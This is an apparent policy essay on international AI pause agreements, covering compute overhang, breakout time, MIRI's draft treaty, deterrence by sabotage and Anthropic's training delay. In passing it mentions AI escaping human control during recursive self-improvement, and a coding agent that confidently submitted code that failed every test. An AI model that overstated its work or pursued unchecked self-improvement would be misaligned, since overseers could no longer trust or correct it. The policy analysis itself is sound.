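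However, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) discusses a graph from OpenAI in which the accuracy of newly trained models at predicting text has improved much faster over the past year or so. Some of that improvement may come from extra compute. All the estimates also describe years when researchers could publish and experiment freely, so progress would presumably be slower under a pause that restricted research than under one that restricted only training.

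Delay may still be possible. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) forecasts that if growth in OpenAI's compute slowed as the company expected, models that could complete a month-long software task half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, even without a cap on compute. But the forecast assumes that AI does not take over AI research. Larsen and Dean (2026), who expect that it will, estimate very roughly in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that limiting research on new capabilities to 15 per cent of companies' compute would delay progress by one year.

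### The overhang argument

One objection to a pause is that it would only store up progress for later. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023) defines an overhang as the extent to which leading companies could quickly improve their models if they wanted to and were allowed to, especially by using more compute. During a pause, chipmakers would keep making more and better chips. When it ended, companies could use all of them at once, and several years of progress might arrive in a few months. Society would have less time to adapt, and safety researchers would have had no chance to study the intermediate models.

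The size of the jump depends heavily on what continues during the pause. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, it would grow 119-fold during a five-year pause. If methods also improved threefold each year, the first training runs after the pause could be equivalent to using nearly 29,000 times as much compute as the last runs before it. If research stopped, spending on chips did not grow and only the price of compute fell, the increase would be 3.7-fold.

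The objection has little historical support. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* (2023), a study from AI Impacts, searched several hundred graphs of technical progress for cases where something external halted progress and a catch-up followed, and found no good example. The closest was the land speed record, which stalled when the Second World War began and rose little until 1963, when drivers began using jet engines developed for aircraft. The record then rose very fast for two years but never quite returned to the old trend.

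The study suggests several reasons catching up is rare. Governments tend to extend temporary bans or replace them with permanent rules, as happened after scientists briefly halted experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974. Investors and students move to other fields. Chipmakers would also have less reason to improve AI chips if their main customers had to stop buying them.

The last reason has weakened since 2023. Companies now earn a great deal from running existing models, so a pause on training alone would probably leave chipmakers with plenty of customers. The historical search does show that a jump is not inevitable, but it is less reassuring than it sounds, because outsiders have rarely halted a technology while its most important input kept improving.

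Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, uses overhang to make a different argument against a pause. *Press Play To Continue* (2026) observes that there is little overhang today, because developers already use new ideas about as soon as their chips allow. Leicht considers this lucky, since it keeps progress gradual and confines it to companies with huge, visible data centres, and thinks a pause would forfeit these benefits. *Contra Leicht on AI pauses* (2026) replies that overhang hardly matters beside the acceleration to come when AI replaces human researchers. In response, Leicht predicts that a pause would damage AI companies financially, divert some of their chips to other uses and push determined developers towards methods that need less compute. That is a reasonable worry, but it is nearly the opposite of the usual worry about overhang, since fewer chips would be waiting when the pause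 ended.

Companies would not have to use all their new chips for a sprint after a pause. The economist Li Gan models this in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). A company normally uses half its compute to make its models more capable, and its total compute quadruples each year. If it waits a year, it can follow its original path at the original speed with an eighth of its compute, and use the rest for safety research or customers. A rule on how companies used their compute after a pause could therefore prevent the jump in capabilities, if governments could enforce it on everyone.

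While the pause lasts, the extra chips would mostly help a country that cheated. In a companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan considers a country that is six months behind when the leader stops. It would need 12 months to catch up if it started at once, but less than six months if it waited two years and then broke the agreement in secret. The numbers are illustrative, but it is hard to dispute that catching up would get faster as long as compute keeps growing.

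### When AI does the research

The need for human skill used to be one of the things that would slow a restart, but that is changing because AI now does much of the work. In *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark report that by May 2026 Anthropic's model, Claude, was writing more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's software. In one case an upgrade started to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, the sort of problem that used to take years of experience to solve. Claude tested one setting after another, found the obscure one responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours, where an engineer would have needed two or three days.

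Researchers still seem to be better than AI models at choosing what to do. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session had ended, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time. In 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it did so only about 20 per cent of the time. Using Claude as the judge weakens the test, but the second result suggests that it was not simply favouring suggestions from another copy of itself.

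AI could also preserve skills that would otherwise fade, by helping to record what experts know so that it remains after they retire. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) found that language models can study what experts do, work out some of the knowledge the experts cannot put into words, and help pass it on to novices. Engineers who work with AI also have to write down more. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), a study of software developers, argues that the instructions they write for an AI agent can also teach the next developer.

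The same study warns that unwritten knowledge may "hollow out" as developers hand their work to AI and have fewer chances to teach one another. AI cannot always supply this knowledge. *PRAXIS* (2026) describes a coding agent that lacked a project's unwritten conventions and did not detect that anything was missing. It confidently submitted well-organised code that failed every test.

How fast AI development could resume after a pause may therefore depend on whether existing models kept running. If they did, much of the skill needed to build their successors would survive intact even if nobody practised it. If governments shut them down, companies would have to restart with staff who were out of practice at working without them, and this might take longer than it would have in 2023. But people would resist losing models they use every day, and anyone who wanted to cheat could preserve the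 skill to build new ones by hiding a single copy.

AI that can do research would also make a secret programme easier to staff. Barnett thinks that other countries might notice if a government recruited many of the few top researchers, and that restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective once AI could do their jobs. That may happen soon. Axios reported in *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that Clark saw a more than 60 per cent chance that an AI model will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028.

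Even then, progress would not be instant. Phil Trammell argues in a report listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page that the difficulty of dividing up work and combining the results could still hold back millions of automated researchers. They would also need chips to run on and to test their ideas. As AI does more of the research, a delay depends more on controlling those chips and less on what human researchers remember.

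## AI pause agreements based on breakout time

People who design AI pauses have borrowed the term "breakout time" from nuclear diplomacy. In their proposals, it means the time from breaking a pause to reaching a dangerous capability. They want it to be longer than the time other governments would need to detect and stop the violation.

### Staying well short of the line

An AI pause proposal that circulated in September 2026, shortly before a summit between President Trump and Xi Jinping, is modeled on the 2015 Iran deal, which aimed for a one-year breakout time. The proposal would set the permitted level of AI based on how long a skilled, well-funded team would need to advance from that level to models considered too dangerous. Those are models that can improve AI without human help (full recursive self-improvement) and models that could help someone attack people with biological weapons.

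A level of AI can be harmless and still be too close to a dangerous one. Today's models speed up the research that produces their successors, so progress should get faster as a team approaches the dangerous level. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team needs 12 months to get from 60 to 80 per cent of the way there and only 6 months to cover the rest. If other governments take 9 months to discover a violation, a team that starts from 80 per cent would reach the dangerous level before a rival that had kept the agreement began racing to follow.

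| Where the pause stops | Breakout time | Time left to stop the violator | Violator's lead over the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 per cent of the way | 6 months | None | 9 months |
| 60 per cent | 18 | 9 months | 9 |
| 60 per cent, but the violator has hidden an 80 per cent model | 6 | None | 21 |

The proposal aims for a breakout time of two to three years, which leaves a margin for error because nobody can predict AI progress accurately. A pause designed to give three years would still be useful if it gave only one, but a pause designed to give one year might give only four months.

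Governments could reach the target breakout time by adjusting which models may exist and how many chips anyone may hold. A pause that allowed a stronger model might have the same breakout time as one that allowed a weaker model and twice as many chips. The limits would also change over time. For example, the authority in charge could order the destruction of the strongest permitted model if somebody leaked a more efficient training method, or cut the number of permitted chips if somebody released a powerful open-weight model.

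The proposal estimates that full self-improvement is only one to two years away at current rates of progress, which is shorter than the target breakout time. It therefore calls for governments to destroy the weights of the strongest existing models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. This could set developers back only to the level of the best open-weight models, which it estimates are six to eight months behind. The breakout time would then be between a year and a half and about two years and eight months, so limits on chips would have to add the remaining time. A secret team with fewer people and chips than the whole industry would also take longer than these figures suggest.

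The last row of the table shows the main danger in destroying models. No developer can prove that it has done so, and one that secretly keeps a copy has a much longer lead if everyone else has gone back to weaker models. Hidden warheads cause the same problem in a disarmed world.

Measuring the distance to the line is even harder. In Iran, inspectors could count enrichment machines and weigh uranium, and analysts could calculate the breakout time from the results. No such calculation exists for AI, so the proposal would have to rely on forecasts. Its choice of which models to destroy is based on its author's instinct. Rival governments would probably argue about every estimate, because each one would determine how many chips they could keep.

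Parties might also weaken a pause without openly breaking it. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States built better ships within the weight limits, Britain used a loophole, Italy understated the weight of its ships, and Japan eventually left. If an AI pause's limits changed over time, its parties would have more to argue over than parties to a treaty about ships, but they could also close a loophole faster.

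There also might not be time to negotiate such a complicated agreement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took three years to negotiate. A president who suddenly became alarmed about AI might face something more like the Cuban Missile Crisis, which lasted 13 days and in which about 15 people made the main American decisions. In those conditions, a freeze at the current level would be much easier to agree on, even if it left too short a breakout time. Governments could then negotiate something better during the freeze.

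The United States left the Iran deal after only three years. The proposal attributes this to politics rather than the deal's design, which is reasonable. But politics could also lead a government to leave an AI agreement, and a long breakout time would at least give the other governments some warning if that happened.

### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI has published the most detailed text for a pause agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task. Scher and colleagues expect the halt might have to last for decades. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone,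 and that somebody else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years if only the United States and China stopped.

The agreement measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of arithmetic that chips perform. MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 gives the limits:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring, with American and Chinese inspectors on site |
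| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

These limits are strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about four times the maximum. Without the last rule, a developer could start from a strong existing model and improve it in steps.

Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, a common AI chip, would have to move the chips to a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of the text, would give countries 120 days to do this and would require that inspectors could reach every site within 12 hours of landing at an international airport. The draft lists an H100's speed as 990 trillion operations a second. At half that speed, 16 of them would need about two weeks to reach 10²² FLOP and four years to reach 10²⁴. Under this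 limit, a small group therefore couldn't secretly train a prohibited model in any reasonable time unless it combined several such sets of chips.

It would do much less against a government that openly seized a monitored site. With 100,000 H100s at the same speed, a government would pass the maximum in under six hours. A run 500 times the maximum would take about four months. The agreement lengthens breakout time mainly because the maximum is far below what a dangerous model would probably need, and because inspectors at the site would raise the alarm at once.

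Scher and colleagues accept that keeping the chips might make the breakout time too short. They write that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments decommissioned both the chips and the factories that make them. They chose not to propose this because it would stop people from using existing AI. Mayhew and colleagues found the same conflict between civilian use and a longer breakout time in the case of civil enrichment plants.

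The agreement would also restrict research, because better methods would let a violator do more with the same chips. Scher and colleagues worry about both steady and sudden advances. They cite an estimate that the Transformer design alone cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A similar advance could make a safe limit unsafe without warning. An entirely different approach to AI might need so little computing that counting chips would be useless.

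Inspectors would enforce the research rules through interviews, intelligence and protection for whistle-blowers. They would also check that monitored training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research. Scher and colleagues think this could work because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills, which is few enough to keep track of. But tracking them would mean watching people who had done nothing wrong, a concern the Carnegie Endowment study also raised about monitoring weapons scientists. The small number of people will help less as AI does more of the research.

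This part of the draft is the most out of date. Scher and colleagues wanted the pause to start before anyone built a model that could substantially automate AI research, because after that governments would have to control how people ran models as well as how they trained them. By May 2026, Anthropic's model was writing most of the company's new code. Whether that counts as substantial automation is debatable, but an agreement signed now would probably need controls on running the strongest models, and the draft has few.

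Enforcement starts with questions that a country must answer within five days, and can lead to sanctions and the surrender of chips. As a last resort, the agreement authorises cyberattacks or military attacks on sites developing superintelligence. The United States and China would govern by consensus through an Executive Council that also approves short-notice inspections, so on that wording either could block an inspection of itself. The earlier draft gave the decision to a majority of 15 countries, which would have been better on this point but less likely to attract the two governments that matter most. The two countries would also keep watching each other with their own intelligence agencies.

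Under MIRI's draft, a country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and cooperate while the others made sure it did not keep the means to build superintelligence. Unlike O'Hanlon's nuclear treaty, which would let a state rearm if a rival cheated, the draft gives countries no right to match a violator, because MIRI thinks a second superintelligence would be as dangerous as the first. It is hard to imagine a great power handing over its chips when it left, but a year's notice would at least give the others time to prepare.

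### How the halt would end

Critics of the MIRI agreement object that it has no exit plan. Many would rather slow AI down and keep using it for safety research. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes one such plan, from the non-profit research group AI Futures Project, that would delay superintelligence until 2040. The plan's supporters argue that a halt lasting decades gives governments many chances to change their minds, and they report that such agreements often break down in war games. They also think that stronger models, kept under tight control, could help researchers work out how to make AI safe, and that a ban on much AI research would slow that work.

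Defenders of the agreement usually reply that it creates a body that can lift the restrictions when it has good reason to. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for this, including several years of successful safety research, agreement among experts that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a single development project under worldwide monitoring. Defenders add that people who have seen the results of that research will be better able to decide the details. They also doubt that the two plans differ much in practice, since both would require nearly the same inspections and chip controls.

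Both sides have a point. The conditions are an exit plan of sorts, but nobody has said how long meeting them would take or who would pay for the research. The nuclear comparison also shows a problem with the AI Futures Project's plan. If the permitted models keep improving, they become more useful for safety research but also get closer to the danger line, which shortens the breakout time. Inspectors would have to work faster every year to compensate. MIRI's plan postpones this problem until the halt ends.

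### Threatening to disable a rival's project

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect neither plan to come first. They reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it, and because without verification each side would assume that the other was continuing in secret. They propose deterrence by sabotage, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state seeks dominance through AI, its rivals disable the project, and a state that expects this should see no point in trying.

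A rival might first spy on the project, then secretly corrupt its training, then openly attack its data centres through their computer networks or power supply, and finally bomb them. Hendrycks and colleagues think bombing would probably be unnecessary. They argue that states would have good reason to act because the project could leave them at the mercy of its owner if it succeeded, or leave nobody in control of the AI if it failed.

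Schell's weaponless deterrence also discourages a state from trying for a monopoly, but by a nearly opposite method.

| | Weaponless deterrence | Deterrence by sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| What rivals threaten to do | Build weapons of their own | Disable the project |
| When they must do it | Soon after the violator has weapons | Before the project succeeds |
| What they need | Plants and staff that survive an attack | Good intelligence and a target they can reach |
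| Effect of well-protected sites | Makes deterrence stronger | Makes deterrence weaker |
| If they find out too late | They can still catch up | The threat has failed |

Drell and Jeanloz wanted to bury weapons plants so that a state could still rebuild after an attack and nobody could gain by striking first. Hendrycks and colleagues want data centres to stay vulnerable, because in their proposal states deter each other by threatening to sabotage them. They suggest that states formally agree not to fortify data centres, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972. They think fortifying would be a poor choice in any case. An underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and would be hard to cool and expand, and a rival could sabotage it during construction.

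Weaponless deterrence is slower than sabotage, but it can still work if a violation is discovered late, as long as a short monopoly is not decisive. Sabotage works only if the violator's breakout time exceeds the detection lag by enough for other states to plan and carry out an attack. If AI research speeds up, that gap shrinks, so sabotage becomes harder when states would most want to use it.

Secrecy can also undermine deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which makes a covert attack easy to pass off as bad luck. Such an attack might delay a project, but a victim that blames a bug has not learned that its rivals will stop it, so it may try again. To deter it, a rival has to reveal at least that it is ready to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise this and recommend that states agree on what each level of escalation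 means.

States would also have to agree on which projects are threatening. A large data centre may be serving ordinary customers, so Hendrycks and colleagues want inspections that would lead rivals to leave such sites alone. AI systems might carry out these inspections and report only whether a site is complying. Their plan therefore needs much of the verification that a pause would, while MIRI's draft also relies on force, since it authorises attacks on violators. The plans differ mainly in order, because MIRI starts with rules backed by force, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues start with force that gives states a reason to accept rules.

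The attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026 are the closest precedent, and they count against relying on sabotage alone. Israel and its allies had sabotaged and threatened Iran's nuclear programme for years without persuading Iran to stop enriching uranium. After the bombing, officials disagreed about whether it had delayed Iran by months or years. An AI project that kept copies of its model weights elsewhere might recover much faster, although it would still need replacement chips.

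### Anthropic's six-week delay

Without an agreement, companies can only slow themselves down. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident prompted the decision and that the company would wait longer if necessary. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend.

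In a passage reproduced in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei calls the delay very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It is a very substantial commercial sacrifice, but the median estimate from the AI Futures Project's model is that it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this estimate is slightly too low, and points out that Anthropic did not stop its research. Its staff could keep developing methods with the models they had.

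Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, not to use each new leading model for research on improving AI until 14 days after training it. This targets the feedback loop more directly. Lifland estimates that if the company kept up this practice throughout a period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. The delay grows because each generation of models helps build the next.

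Amodei has proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days for all the leading companies. He had earlier hoped that pacing might gain an extra year or two. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model of AI progress and estimates that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by only about four months, because researchers would keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. The estimate comes from one group's model and has wide uncertainty, but the reason for the small effect is easy to believe.

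The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. He thinks the driver should stop. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

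The delay is also hard to check. Some readers of the announcement wondered whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would have moved on to other work anyway. Others thought an employee would expose a sham, which is plausible in a company whose staff care about the subject. In September, after earlier slowdowns, the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that the world needed predictable, verifiable pacing rather than "ad hoc decisions to slow down". In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for such pacing.

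A delay at one company changes breakout time little, because its rivals keep developing their models. Fudan University describes a pause proposal that includes the same argument, that a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind without making the world much safer. Better protection for the model weights may matter more than the six-week delay. A thief who steals the strongest model starts from the frontier, so preventing theft lengthens the breakout time of everyone who is behind.

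### Where the nuclear comparison holds

The comparison works best for scarce inputs, which are advanced chips for AI and fissile material for nuclear weapons. Chips are easier to control in one respect, because a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits, whereas several countries can supply parts for enrichment plants. But a large stock of chips is already in private hands, and better methods reduce the number that a violator needs. The amount of fissile material in a bomb has not fallen comparably. Unlike stored plutonium, chips also help developers make further advances.

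Inspection is harder for AI. Inspectors can measure how far a sample of uranium has been enriched, but a chip training a new model looks much like one running an existing model for customers. Scher and colleagues would begin with inspectors who have continuous physical access and replace some of them with tamper-resistant devices once these exist. Large data centres are easy to find because they use enormous amounts of power, but research is harder to detect. Its nearest nuclear equivalent is warhead design, which is much harder for inspectors to observe than the production of fissile material.

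Countries would also give up more civil benefit under an AI pause than under nuclear disarmament. A country that renounces nuclear weapons can keep its nuclear power stations, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty promises it help with peaceful uses. MIRI's draft copies this bargain by letting members run existing models and denying chips to countries that stay out. It would also allow specialised systems, for example in medicine. But members would lose whatever better general models could have done for them, and that loss would grow every year. States that gave up nuclear weapons faced no similar growing loss. Supporters of a pause reply that the risk justifies the sacrifice, but governments that doubted the risk would have a steadily stronger reason to leave.

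The greatest uncertainty is whether a short lead could be decisive. The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years and did not give the United States control of the world. Hendrycks and colleagues think an AI lead might be decisive, because AI that automated research could compress a decade of progress into a year. A rival six months behind would then be the equivalent of five years behind. They suggest the leader might find an enemy's missile submarines or build defences that stopped its missiles, and that the leader's advantage could last indefinitely.

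If they are right, the ability to match a rival would deter hardly anyone, because matching would come too late. Only prevention would work, whether by agreement or by sabotage. So far, leads of a few months between AI companies have not been decisive, but none of those companies has fully automated its research. The United States, Russia and China also still have nuclear weapons, which the victims of a nuclear breakout in a disarmed world would lack. If one of these countries fell behind in AI, the leading state would have to be very sure that it could neutralise those weapons before it tried to dictate terms.
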